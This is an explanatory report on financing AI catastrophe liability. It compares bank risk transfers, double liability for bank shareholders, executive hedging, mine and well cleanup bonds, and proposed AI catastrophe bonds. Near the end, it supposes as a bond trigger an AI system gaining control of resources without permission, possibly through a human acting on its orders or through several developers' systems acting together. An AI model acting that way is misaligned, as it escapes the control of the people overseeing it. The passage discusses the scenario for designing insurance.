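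But the cash can come from another bank. In a second example from the Basel Committee, an investor buys a $100 note that takes the losses on a pool. It pays $40 itself and borrows $60 from a bank for six months, using the note as collateral. If losses reduce the note's value to $30 and the investor has no other money, the investor loses its $40 and the lending bank loses $30. The bank that bought the protection is safe because it already has the $100, but part of the loss has returned to the banking system.

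Nobody knows how common this is. The Bank of England's supervisors questioned some large international banks and linked such lending to about 10% of the global market, which may be an underestimate because they didn't ask every lender. Osberghaus and Schepens, whom the Basel Committee cites, found that euro area banks' lending to some protection sellers rose around the time those sellers entered a deal. The European Central Bank has warned that these loans could leave hidden risks in the banking system with less capital behind them overall. The loans also fall due in three to twelve months, while the protection typically lasts for years, so investors may have to refinance during a crisis.

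Banks face a similar problem when the protection expires. A typical deal in the European Union lasts two to four years, but banks often want to lend to the same customers for longer. If investors withdraw in a recession, many banks could need new capital at once. *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers* describes the risks as modest for now. The Basel Committee notes that the market has grown during years of low credit losses, so large losses haven't yet tested it.

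### Could the seller pay after an AI catastrophe?

AIG's case shows why a payer's current assets are not enough to judge its promise to pay. The promise is worth no more than the assets the payer can reach when payment is due, after the triggering event has happened and everyone else with a claim has asked for money.

Suppose a law requires the developer in the worked example to buy $100 billion of liability cover against its $200 billion disaster, and the developer buys it from a seller with $120 billion in assets. The disaster halves the value of those assets and triggers $60 billion in claims from the seller's other customers. The seller then owes $160 billion but has only $60 billion, so it pays 37.5 cents on the dollar, and the developer's victims get $37.5 billion from the policy instead of $100 billion.

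The developer has no reason to avoid this seller, because the developer loses its own $50 billion in the disaster whether or not the seller pays in full. At a 2% yearly chance of disaster, a seller that will pay the full $100 billion must charge at least $2 billion a year to break even, while one that will pay $37.5 billion can charge $0.75 billion. The developer would choose the cheaper policy, just as AIG's customers mostly wanted whatever satisfied their regulators. The law would have to set a standard for the seller as well as an amount of cover.

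An AI catastrophe could weaken many payers at once. Insurers usually rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but thousands of companies may run the same model, and a flaw in it could affect all of them on the same day. An insurer that covered the developer might also cover those companies, and might hold technology shares that fall after the disaster. If the accident disrupted electricity or payments, businesses would also claim on their ordinary policies. A developer that relied on its investors for a rescue, as Trout expects OpenAI and Anthropic would, might not get one, because those investors' stakes would have just lost much of their value.

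Funded protection avoids most of this if an independent trustee holds the money in safe assets such as government bonds, but it would be expensive. In the Basel Committee's example, investors earn five percentage points more than the risk-free interest rate. At that price, $100 billion of funded cover would cost the developer $5 billion a year, against an expected payout of $2 billion. Finding the money would also be hard. The Basel Committee's figures imply that investors took on only about €12 billion of risk from euro area banks through synthetic transfers in 2024, and those investors had decades of loan records to study.

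Some accidents would not need funded cover. If a model's error at one hospital group caused $1 billion of harm, a large, diversified insurer could pay from its ordinary assets, and making it set aside cash would add cost for little benefit. The case for setting aside cash is strongest for the largest losses, because they are the most likely to damage the insurer as well as the developer.

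## Bank shareholders and executives with personal money at risk

When AIG collapsed, its shareholders lost most of their investment but owed nothing towards its debts. Limited liability gives the owners of almost all modern companies this protection. Shareholders in most American banks did not have it until the 1930s. If their bank failed, they lost the value of their shares and could also have to pay towards its debts from their own savings.

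The usual rule was double liability, which a chapter in the Heritage Foundation's *Prosperity Unleashed* (2017) explains and argues for bringing back. Someone who held a share with a face value of $100 could owe up to another $100. Suppose a bank with 10,000 such shares failed owing $600,000 more than its assets were worth. The receiver, the official who wound up the bank, would demand $60 per share. If the shortfall were $1.5 million, the receiver could demand only $100 per share, or $1 million in all, and the creditors would lose the other $500,000.

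Congress imposed double liability on shareholders of national banks, which hold federal charters, in the 1860s. By 1910, 31 states had imposed it on bank shareholders too. Colorado had triple liability, and California set no limit.

The legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller calculated in 1992 that federal authorities recovered $68.4 million from shareholders of failed national banks between 1865 and 1934, equal to 28.3% of the creditors' losses. This was a little over half of what the authorities had demanded. Even if every shareholder had paid in full, the payments would have covered at most about 57% of the losses.

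Many of the shareholders were the banks' own managers and directors, who were often in financial trouble by the time the bank failed. Collecting from shareholders was also slow and led to more than 50 Supreme Court rulings. According to the OCC's *Shareholder Double Liability*, a history by the federal regulator of national banks, winding up a bank could take several years. The regulator therefore needed the power to demand money from shareholders more than once, so that depositors didn't have to wait until the end to be paid.

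### Selling shares to people who couldn't pay

Each national bank shareholder was liable only for their own shares. If one couldn't pay, the others didn't have to make up the difference, so the creditors lost the money. Shareholders could therefore try to escape liability by transferring their shares to someone who couldn't pay.

Suppose a director with 500 shares learned that the bank in the example was about to fail. At $60 a share, the director would soon owe $30,000. If the director first transferred the shares to a clerk with no savings, the clerk would owe the $30,000 but be unable to pay it. The transfer would cost the director almost nothing, and the depositors would bear the whole loss.

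The Supreme Court held in *Bowden v. Johnson* (1883) that a shareholder who transferred shares to someone who couldn't pay still owed the money if the shareholder knew the bank was failing and made the transfer to escape liability. But the receiver had to prove what the shareholder had known, which is difficult when the evidence is in the shareholder's head.

Under the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, anyone who transferred shares in the sixty days before a bank stopped meeting its obligations was still liable for them, even if they hadn't known the bank was in trouble. They owed only what the new owner failed to pay, so sellers had a reason to find a solvent buyer. A director who saw trouble coming three months ahead could sell before the sixty days began, and the receiver would still have to prove that the director had known.

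Sixty days would be too short for AI, because a flaw in a model could stay hidden for years after release, giving the people most likely to know about it plenty of time to sell their shares. A longer period would make a great many innocent investors liable. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that 857 million Anthropic shares were traded on the company's first day on the market. Par value would also be useless as a measure of liability, because American companies now often set it at a fraction of a cent.

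A legislator could base the liability on market value instead. If the owners of the $50 billion developer in the worked example had to pay up to another $50 billion, they would have $100 billion to lose, which is just enough to make the $1 billion safety measure worth its cost. But if receivers could collect only half of the extra $50 billion, as they did from bank shareholders, the owners would have $75 billion to lose. The measure would then save them $0.75 billion a year, so they still wouldn't buy it.

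### Were liable bankers more careful?

Comparisons between states give mixed results. Grossman (2001) and Mitchener and Richardson (2013) found that banks in double-liability states failed less often and held more assets they could quickly turn into cash. The evidence on borrowing conflicts. Macey and Miller found that banks under double liability borrowed more relative to their capital, and Bodenhorn (2015) found the same for early American banks. Later papers disagree about whether Grossman's results on borrowing support this finding.

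Heavier borrowing didn't necessarily put depositors in more danger. According to a paper quoted by the economist Kling, a shareholder's promise to pay again works like extra capital but doesn't appear in the bank's accounts. A bank with $100 of capital, $900 of deposits and shareholders who owe up to another $100 looks weaker than a bank with $150 of capital, $850 of deposits and no extra liability. But if the receiver can collect $50 of that extra $100, both banks have $150 to absorb losses.

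The larger problem is that states chose their own rules. Several adopted double liability after the panic of 1907, so states with weak banks and frightened legislators might have been the most likely to have it. A simple comparison between states with and without the rule would then make it look less effective than it was.

Marriage law provides a better test. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied banks in New England from 1867 to 1880. Traditionally, a man's creditors could seize much of the property his wife brought to the marriage. New laws protected that property, but only for couples who married after the law changed. Two bankers in the same state could therefore run similar banks under the same banking rules, but the one who married before the change could have much more to lose.

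Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital, took longer to admit losses, and made more loans that were risky or fraudulent. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most. Bankers who married after the change may have been younger, and perhaps bolder for that reason, but a difference in age wouldn't easily explain this pattern.

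More careful bankers might also have refused to finance worthwhile but risky projects. In a summary of the study, Koudijs and colleagues report testing this with data on about 1,000 firms from the 1870 manufacturing census. Firms were more likely to have adopted steam power, then an expensive new technology, in counties with more bank capital. It made no difference whether the local bank presidents had married before or after the law changed. The extra caution doesn't seem to have held back investment in steam power, though that is only one kind of investment.

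This is the closest evidence from banking to what AI liability proposals assume, because it concerns the people who made the decisions. It also shows how easily laws unrelated to banking can weaken the incentive to avoid risk. Laws protecting married women's property had this effect, though they were not meant to make banks riskier.

### How an executive hedges with a collar

Congress ended double liability for new national bank shares in 1933 and let banks end it for existing shares from 1937. Executives today rarely owe anything when their company fails, so companies pay them partly in shares to make them lose money when the company does badly. An executive can undo much of this exposure with a zero-cost collar.

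A collar combines a put option, which lets its owner sell a share at a fixed price, with a call option, which lets its owner buy one at a fixed price. Suppose an executive owns a million shares worth $100 each. She buys puts that let her sell them to a bank at $90 each, and sells calls that let the bank buy them at $115 each. If the calls bring in as much as the puts cost, she pays nothing up front.

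| Share price when the options expire | Her shares | The collar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 million | +$70 million | $90 million |
| $90 | $90 million | 0 | $90 million |
| $115 | $115 million | 0 | $115 million |
| $200 | $200 million | −$85 million | $115 million |

She can now lose at most $10 million. She still owns and votes the shares, so she looks as committed as before in a simple list of shareholdings. The bank bases the collar's terms mainly on how much the share price tends to move, and those terms stay fixed until the options expire, so she pays nothing extra for the collar if she cancels a safety test the next day. The collar therefore fails the second of the three tests, although a large bank could probably pay.

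CFA Institute's *The Ethics of Hedging by Executives* (2013) gives three reasons why executives hedge their shares rather than sell them. Hedging lets them defer capital gains tax, avoid alarming other investors, and get around restrictions on sales. Besides collars, they can use an equity swap, in which they give up the return on their shares in exchange for the return on something else. In a prepaid variable forward, they take cash now and promise to deliver shares later, with the number of shares depending on the price. In an exchange fund, they swap their shares for a stake in a pool of many companies' shares.

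### How often insiders hedged

In *Managerial Ownership, Incentive Contracting, and the Use of Zero-Cost Collars*, Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon (2001) found that mainly senior insiders used collars and swaps, which cut their effective ownership by about 25% on average. Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy (2009) then collected data on more than 2,000 hedges made from 1996 to 2006 by chief executives, finance chiefs, directors and large shareholders. Hedging became more common over the period, and for some types of hedge the insiders covered an average of 30% of their holdings.

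These averages describe only insiders who hedged, and those insiders still kept most of their exposure. Two thousand hedges in eleven years is fewer than 200 a year across the whole American stock market, so most executives apparently either didn't hedge or sold their shares openly.

The timing of the hedges is more troubling. Share prices reversed after two of the types of hedge, as they would if insiders had hedged near a peak. A later paper, *Why Do Insiders Hedge Their Ownership?* (Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy, 2015), found that the use of forwards and collars looked like deliberate timing, while insiders seemed to use exchange funds mainly to diversify. An AI executive who knew about an undisclosed flaw could use a collar in the same way. The insiders who most need an incentive to act on bad news would then be the most likely to have protected themselves from it.

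None of this measures whether executives ran their companies less carefully after they hedged. Boards may have good reasons to allow hedging. An executive with her whole fortune in one company may turn down risks that its shareholders, who own many companies, would like her to take. Hedging makes her more willing to take those risks. That may suit the shareholders, but people outside the company who would be hurt in an accident are better off if she stays cautious. So the public can't rely on a board that looks after its shareholders to ban hedging.

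### Disclosure, bans and clawbacks

Company policies were once lax. In *Survey Results*, a February 2009 poll about insider trading policies, only 37% of the 90 respondents reported a ban on hedges such as collars and forward sales, and only 23% reported one on pledging shares as security for a loan. Pledging can work like a hedge if the lender can't pursue the borrower's other assets, which is why Regulation RR requires full recourse.

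Section 955 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires companies to disclose their hedging policies but doesn't ban hedging. Under the rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2018, a listed company must describe any policy on whether employees and directors may hedge its shares. A company with no policy must say so or state that it generally allows hedging. Disclosure puts pressure on a board only if its investors dislike hedging.

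The European Union goes further for banks. Its 2013 capital requirements directive makes banks defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff whose work affects the bank's risk, and the bank can cancel the deferred part if results turn out badly. These staff must promise not to use personal hedges or insurance to offset that risk to their pay. If a trader has €800,000 of deferred pay and secretly buys a contract that pays €800,000 when the bank's shares collapse, she has broken the promise, but the bank may never find out. European guidelines call for spot checks on staff accounts, but these would probably miss a hedge in a relative's name.

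A third rule stops companies from hedging on an executive's behalf. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to claw back executives' bonuses if they were based on accounts that the company later had to correct. This applies to the previous three years, and the executive must repay even if she did nothing wrong. If she received $10 million and the corrected accounts justify only $6 million, she owes the company $4 million. A company that indemnified her would be giving the $4 million back, so the SEC banned such indemnities. It also barred companies from paying for insurance against a clawback, though executives may still buy that insurance with their own money.

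The indemnity ban is easier to enforce than the EU's promise because auditors can see a company's payments in its accounts. But an AI catastrophe wouldn't trigger the clawback unless the company also had to correct its accounts, so a clawback for AI safety would need its own trigger.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, make personal hedges harder to police. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reports that lawyers are urging companies to bar employees from betting on their employer in these markets. GoDaddy's insider trading policy already covers them. An engineer could buy a contract that pays if a model's release is delayed or a regulator opens an investigation, without trading any shares. Executives can also bet against the whole technology sector, so a ban on hedging only their own company's shares would still leave them a useful hedge.

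### What Anthropic's founders have at stake

Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, shows how much personal money the people running a frontier developer can have at risk. Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83 and announced that existing holders would sell 23.6 million of them. The sellers were its seven co-founders. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) calculates that each received about $280 million and that chief executive Dario Amodei sold about 1.4% of his shares. Varghese's *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic’s IPO?* (2026) reports that each founder kept a stake worth nearly $20 billion.

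For now, the founders can't sell more because of lock-up agreements, which bar insiders from selling for a period after a company lists and usually forbid hedging too. Anthropic's agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares it has yet to issue. But the agreements are meant to protect the share price, and they end within about a year. The founders can sell 29% of their shares about 180 days after the listing. Other insiders and staff could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day.

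Anthropic's founders could reduce their financial exposure by selling shares without losing control of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the offering, describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and has no claim on profits. It is held by a company that the founders set up together. Founders who sell shares usually give up the votes attached to them, but Anthropic's founders would keep the special share's votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects them to run the company indefinitely.

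The same document also describes the opposite kind of check, a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. The trustees don't lose money in an accident, but they also don't profit from a risky release. If the main danger is that everyone making decisions profits from moving fast, these trustees may be more useful than another person with a large stake.

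The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO* reported that, before the listing, Anthropic considered making all employees sell their shares through preset trading plans. Such plans make it harder to sell on inside information, the problem Bettis and colleagues found with collars. But they don't keep employees' money at risk, because the sales go ahead on schedule whatever happens.

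Investors will learn more about Anthropic's rules on hedging in 2027. Companies must include the section 955 disclosure in the statement they send to shareholders before director elections, and listed companies must also publish their insider trading policies with their annual reports.

Older technology companies differ in what they let executives do with their shares. Microsoft bars its directors and executive officers from hedging or pledging its shares. Tesla has let Elon Musk, who also controls the developer xAI, use his Tesla shares as collateral to borrow up to $3.5 billion or 25% of their value, whichever is lower. This cap limits how much of a loss he could pass on to a lender.

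### Would a founder respond to personal losses?

A founder who expects to become vastly richer may care little about a small chance of losing everything. Suppose a founder has $20 billion in shares and $280 million in cash. Releasing a model now, without six more months of testing, would raise the value of the shares by 3%, or $600 million, but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless. The expected loss of $200 million is smaller than the gain, so a founder who cares only about the average outcome would release the model even without a hedge.

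Putting the founder's cash at risk as well would add only $2.8 million to the expected loss. A rule would have to put almost $40 billion at risk on top of the shares to change the decision, and the founder wouldn't have that much after the disaster. Double liability raised money because bank shareholders had assets besides their bank shares, whereas a founder whose fortune is almost entirely in one company is personally judgment-proof.

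But most people don't care only about averages. *Do stock options overcome managerial risk aversion?* discusses research on executives paid in options, which gain without limit when the share price rises and can't fall below zero. In theory this should encourage gambling, but it can discourage an executive who strongly dislikes risk and can't diversify.

The same founder makes a different choice if each halving of wealth feels equally bad, a common assumption in economics called logarithmic utility. Falling from $20 billion to $280 million is then bad enough that the founder waits for the tests. But if the founder had first sold another $1.1 billion of shares, less than 6% of the stake, the fall would be small enough that the founder would release the model. Hedging the same amount would have a similar effect. On these assumptions, a ban on hedging matters a great deal even when insiders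 would hedge only a small part of what they own, and the 29% that Anthropic's founders will be able to sell is far more than enough to change the decision.

Real founders could fall on either side. Anthropic's founders have said they intend to give 80% of their shares to charity, though 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026) notes that this is voluntary and that they can withdraw it. Someone who plans to give money away may value the twentieth billion nearly as much as the first, because it can still help people. Such a founder would care more about the average outcome, and so be more inclined to release the model. The New England bankers did respond to personal losses, but a bank president in 1870 had no prospect of a gain on this scale.

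Pay rules may work better on managers lower in the company. A manager who decides whether a model has passed its tests might have $3 million in deferred pay and no prospect of making billions. Losing the deferred pay would hurt, and the company could make it depend on that manager's own decisions. But a founder with 50.1% of the votes can overrule the manager.

Kling prefers prison terms for the managers of failed banks. An executive can't transfer a prison sentence to someone else or buy insurance against serving it, and prison would frighten a billionaire at least as much as someone on an ordinary salary. But a fair court would want proof of what the executive knew. Receivers had the same problem with shareholders who sold their shares before a bank failed.

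## Cleanup bonds for mines and wells, and bonds proposed for AI

Bank shareholders under double liability owed money only after their bank had failed, and by then many of them couldn't pay. American regulators ask mine and well operators for security before they dig or drill, and return it once the operator has cleaned up the site. Two recent proposals would have AI developers issue bonds too, but different kinds of bond put the loss on different people. The table shows who bears a loss, up to the amount of the bond.

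| Arrangement | If the firm can pay | If the firm is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | The firm | The firm, which forfeits its deposit |
| Surety bond | The firm, which repays the surety | The surety |
| Self-bond | The firm | The public |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Investors |

A cash deposit gives the firm a direct reason to do the cleanup, since the firm gets the money back only afterwards. A surety bond also gives the surety a reason to turn away firms that look likely to default. A self-bond is the firm's unsecured promise to pay, which adds nothing to the obligation the firm already has. Under a catastrophe bond, investors bear the loss even when the firm could easily have paid it.

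### Coal companies that guaranteed their own cleanup

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires coal companies to restore the land they mine, generally to its approximate original shape, and replant it. Before mining starts, the company must submit a reclamation plan and a bond. The regulator, usually a state agency, sets the bond at its estimate of the cost of finishing the plan if the company doesn't. Regulators held $10.2 billion in these bonds in 2017, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Surety bonds made up 76% of the total, cash and other collateral 12%, and self-bonds 12%.

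The act lets each state decide whether to accept self-bonds. To qualify, a company needs a history of solvency and continuous operation. It must also have a bond rating of "A" or higher, a net worth of at least $10 million, or American fixed assets of at least $20 million. Its self-bonds can't exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States.

The 25% limit works badly when coal prices fall. A company with a net worth of $4 billion can self-bond $1 billion of cleanup. If a slump cuts its net worth to $1 billion, the limit drops to $250 million, and the company has to find $750 million of other security when sureties are most reluctant to issue it bonds. State regulators also had trouble applying the limit because they often didn't know what a company had self-bonded elsewhere. The federal mining office designed the tests in 1983 so that regulators wouldn't need to hire financial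 experts.

Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the country's largest coal companies, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. GAO, citing the federal mining office, puts their self-bonds at about $2 billion, but Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines' Self-Bonding* (2016) puts them at roughly $3.6 billion, based on securities filings. *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* attributes $2.4 billion of a national total of $3.86 billion to bankrupt companies.

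Wyoming's experience shows how little a regulator can do at that point. In 2015 the state decided that one operator no longer qualified to self-bond and ordered it to replace its $411 million self-bond, but the operator went bankrupt before doing so. Closing its mines would have cut off the revenue that was supposed to pay for the cleanup, so the state let it keep mining without a valid bond. In return, Wyoming got a $61 million claim that ranked ahead of other creditors, or about 15 cents for each dollar of the self-bond.

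The operator replaced the bond in its bankruptcy settlement, about 17 months after the state's order. By October 2017, according to the Interior Department, all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. So the public seems to have avoided a large cleanup bill, probably because the companies wanted to keep mining and needed valid bonds to do so.

The outcome was different for black lung benefits, which coal companies could also self-insure. GAO found that Alpha had posted only $12 million of collateral when responsibility for an estimated $494 million of benefits passed to a federal fund. Alpha didn't need to keep that obligation in order to mine. A self-bond may therefore be worth something while a regulator can stop the company from earning future profits, but an AI developer might have no future profits to lose after a catastrophe.

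GAO asked Congress to consider ending self-bonding, which would require amending the 1977 act. Coal was the only mining or energy industry GAO had reviewed in which federal rules allowed the practice. The government had abolished it for gold, copper and other hardrock mines in 2001, reasoning that a company sound enough to self-bond could easily get other security. The Western Organization of Resource Councils (WORC), which represents landowners and environmental interests, made a similar case about coal in 2018, according to Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine 'self-bonds'*. WORC argued that the remaining self-bonders had good credit ratings and that surety bonds seemed fairly cheap. If that is right, self-bonding saves sound companies little and mainly leaves the public exposed if their finances deteriorate.

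Conventional bonds have a better record. Operators forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. Outside states' shared bond pools, the money covered the required cleanup in 52% of cases and fell short in 22%. In the rest, regulators hadn't yet worked out the cost.

A company can delay cleanup even when its bond covers the full cost. In a letter to GAO, House Natural Resources Committee Democrats complained that some companies were idling mines and stalling reclamation to save money. An idle mine earns nothing towards its cleanup, so the regulator is more likely to need the bond the longer the mine stays idle.

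### Oil and gas bonds that cover a fraction of the cost

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner has to seal it, or it may leak methane and contaminate groundwater. On federal land, plugging a well and restoring the surface costs $71,000 on average, according to the Bureau of Land Management, which leases the land. The average bond in 2019 was $2,122 per well. Both figures appear in *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026), a fact sheet from Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns for higher bonds.

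The bonds were small because the government had set the minimums in 1951 and 1960 and never adjusted them for inflation. An operator could cover all its wells in a state with a single $25,000 bond, however many it had. The bureau could have demanded more, but 82% of bonds stayed at the minimum.

In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management raised its minimum bond amounts and stopped accepting bonds that covered a company's wells nationwide. In 2026 it proposed restoring the old minimums and asked whether to bring back nationwide bonds (Bureau of Land Management, 2026). The table compares the old and 2024 minimums with the cleanup costs that Taxpayers for Common Sense calculated.

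| | Statewide bond | Bond for one lease |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum under the 2024 rule | $500,000 | $150,000 |
| Minimum proposed in 2026 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Cleanup cost, median bond | $497,000 | $71,000 |
| Cleanup cost, average bond | $4,686,000 | $994,000 |

The average is far higher than the median because a few operators have so many wells. These figures imply that the median statewide bond covers seven wells and the average one covers 66. The 2024 minimum therefore suits the median operator but covers only about 11% of the cleanup cost for the average bond. For a lease with one well, the minimum is twice the average cleanup cost. A minimum set per well would be fairer to small operators and would cost large ones far more.

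The bureau's main reason for going back is the effect on small operators. It argues that sureties demand collateral and high premiums from them, and that many can't get the larger bonds. Some of that is appropriate, since a surety should charge more when it is more likely to have to pay. But a surety that can't tell a careful small firm from a careless one will charge both the same, and the careful one may have to stop drilling.

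The Bureau of Land Management concedes that lower minimums could weaken operators' incentive to clean up. It plans to rely on its power to raise individual bonds, which it now reviews at least every five years. It also requires bonds covering the full cleanup cost from operators when more than half of their wells are idle. These reviews are stricter than the old ones, but the bureau had the same basic power when it left 82% of bonds at the minimum.

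Estimates of what the change would cost vary widely. Taxpayers for Common Sense puts the public's exposure at $6.2 billion. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that operators abandon every producing well on federal land and the public pays all cleanup costs beyond the bonds. In an analysis quoted in WORC's *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision Could Devastate Parts of the Rural West*, the bureau estimates that operators would save $7.4 million to $15.2 million a year, while the bureau and the public would lose $1.3 million to $3.0 million a year. At $71,000 a well, that loss is enough to clean up only 18 to 42 wells a year.

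The comment period closed on August 24, 2026, and the 2024 minimums stay in the regulations unless the Bureau of Land Management issues a final rule. The bureau's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* gives operators with existing statewide bonds until June 22, 2027, to meet those minimums.

### Selling old wells to weak companies

Small bonds also make it profitable to sell wells to buyers who can't pay for cleanup. Suppose a well will earn another $40,000 and then cost $71,000 to plug. To a large company that expects to pay for the plugging, the well is worth minus $31,000. But if the bond is $3,873, the federal average per well in 2023, the well is worth about $36,000 to a buyer with no other assets, who can collect the $40,000, abandon the well and forfeit the bond.

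The large company could even pay the buyer $10,000 to take the well, and both would gain. The public would be left with about $67,000 of plugging costs that no bond covers. If the buyer had to post the full $71,000, the well would be worth minus $31,000 to the buyer too, and the sale would make sense only if the buyer could run the well more cheaply.

Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, looked for this pattern in American data. Companies often sold wells, particularly low-earning ones, which were especially likely to go to companies with less revenue. After a sale, wells produced about as much as similar wells that hadn't been sold, but were less likely to be plugged.

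A buyer with low costs could have a good reason to keep an old well open, so a lower plugging rate doesn't prove that anyone was avoiding cleanup costs. But it does leave more unplugged wells with companies less able to pay to plug them. The country already has an estimated 2.1 million unplugged abandoned wells, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Hausman, whom Peterman quotes, wants rules that cover every well, whoever owns it.

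Offshore rules deal with the problem by keeping previous owners liable. If the buyer of an offshore well can't pay to plug it, the government can pursue the seller, which gives the seller a reason to choose a solvent buyer or insist on security. The consultancy Opportune (2023) credits this rule for the fact that taxpayers had never had to pay to plug a well in federal waters. Opportune was arguing against tougher bonding rules, so its account deserves some caution. The Interior Department proposed new rules on offshore financial security in March 2026 (Opportune, *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, 2026).

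The ARCH Act's clause on released model weights similarly keeps the original developer liable for five years. An AI bond rule without such a clause would give a large developer a reason to hand its riskiest model to a company with few assets.

### What happened when Texas demanded more

Texas provides the best evidence that stricter financial security requirements make firms behave better. A 2001 state law required drillers to buy private coverage for damage beyond their own assets. According to an American Economic Association summary of research on the law, insurers set premiums based on a driller's finances and safety record. A careless firm could therefore expect to pay more.

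Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the law's effects by using differences in when it reached each firm. Texas had assigned each firm a month in which to renew its licence, and from around March 2002 firms came under the new requirement when they renewed. Two similar firms could therefore face it months apart only because their renewal months differed. A change in the oil price would have affected both at once, so a difference between them at renewal time suggests the law had an effect. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* gives further checks on the firms that left, survived in or entered the industry.

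Small firms produced less, and their environmental records improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests that it may have cost society more than it was worth.

This fits the judgment-proof model, since firms with enough assets to pay for their own damage had less reason to change. But part of the improvement came from production moving from careless firms to careful ones, and that might not happen with AI. A costly bond would probably favour the largest developers, who may not be the most careful.

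### How a catastrophe bond for AI would work

A Texas driller whose wells leaked either lost its own money or paid more for its cover. Catastrophe bonds instead pass the loss to the investors who buy them. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that frontier developers sell these bonds, as insurers already do. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, and Weil is the legal scholar who proposed the punitive damages plan.

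The developer would issue the bond through a special purpose vehicle, a legal entity that holds the investors' money in safe assets and releases some or all of it for payouts after a catastrophe. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, an interest payment that works like an insurance premium. Like the cash-backed protection that banks now buy, the bond is funded in advance, so payouts don't depend on an insurer's ability to pay.

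Investors want much more than their expected loss, particularly for a risk that nobody can model well. Reti and Weil price the coupon, as a share of the money invested, at:

expected loss × (1 + risk multiple)

Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose an average of 2% a year and demand a risk multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, that would cover the coupons on bonds worth $350 million to $500 million. $500 million is 0.25% of the $200 billion disaster in the worked example. Reti and Weil describe this as a starting point and think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, helped by regulation.

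A developer might not buy the bond voluntarily, because with a risk multiple of 5 it would pay $12 million a year for a $100 million bond whose expected payout is $2 million. Reti and Weil answer that developers already face lawsuits and may want protection from large losses, even before courts have settled what they owe. That could persuade a start-up, but a company with $50 billion has little need to insure against losing $100 million. Reti and Weil also suggest that regulators could make the bonds a condition of a licence.

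### The incentive is all in the coupon

Suppose the $100 million bond covers an accident that causes $100 million of harm, and the developer has enough money to pay the damages without the bond. The chance of an accident is 2% a year, and a safety measure would halve it. The measure would save the developer $1 million a year in expected damages without the bond, but nothing with it if the coupon stays at 12% after the developer adopts the measure. Full insurance at a flat premium would have the same effect.

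Reti and Weil propose a floating coupon to address this. An independent body would score each developer's safety practices on a Catastrophic Risk Index, and a better score would lower the coupon. If the measure halved the risk and the index reflected the full reduction, the coupon would drop from 12% to 6%, saving the developer $6 million a year. That is six times what it would have saved without a bond, because investors charge $6 for each dollar they expect to lose. A floating coupon could therefore make the developer more careful than if it had kept the risk.

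But the saving can't exceed the coupon. A developer that pays $10 million a year saves at most $10 million by eliminating the risk completely, and the measure in the worked example costs $1 billion. Reducing its own exposure saves that developer $0.5 billion, so a bond would have to save it the other $0.5 billion. At six cents saved per dollar of bond, one developer would need a bond of about $8.3 billion, which is more than Reti and Weil expect for the whole industry. This also assumes that the payout goes to victims the developer couldn't have paid, rather than reducing the developer's own losses.

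The index has to measure risk, not just company policies. Reti and Weil point to evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour, and hope that a standards body could combine such work into one score. Testing a model's behaviour measures the danger more directly than listing a company's policies. But there have been too few AI catastrophes to check whether a good score predicts fewer of them, whereas an insurer in Texas could look at a driller's past spills.

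A developer also controls much of the information behind its score. Suppose its researchers find a flaw that would raise the expected loss from 2% to 3%. Reporting it would raise the coupon on the $100 million bond from $12 million to $18 million a year, so a developer can save money by looking less hard for flaws. Reti and Weil reply that investors wouldn't buy the bonds without public risk data and outside audits, and they consider the extra transparency a benefit in itself. Audits would help most if the auditors could run their own tests and inspect internal records. If they relied on what the developer chose to report, the developer could keep its coupon lower by not reporting flaws.

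### Who decides that a catastrophe has happened?

Reti and Weil consider several triggers for paying out a bond. It could pay when a court awards damages, which would be accurate but slow. It could also pay when someone detects a defined event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources without permission. That would be faster, but the definition might not cover the disaster that occurs. One of their readers asked whether the event would count if the resources were in the name of a person who took orders from the AI, or if systems from several developers acted together.

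They suggest combining the two, so that a measured event would move the money into escrow and a court ruling would release it. This would stop the money from disappearing during a long case, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

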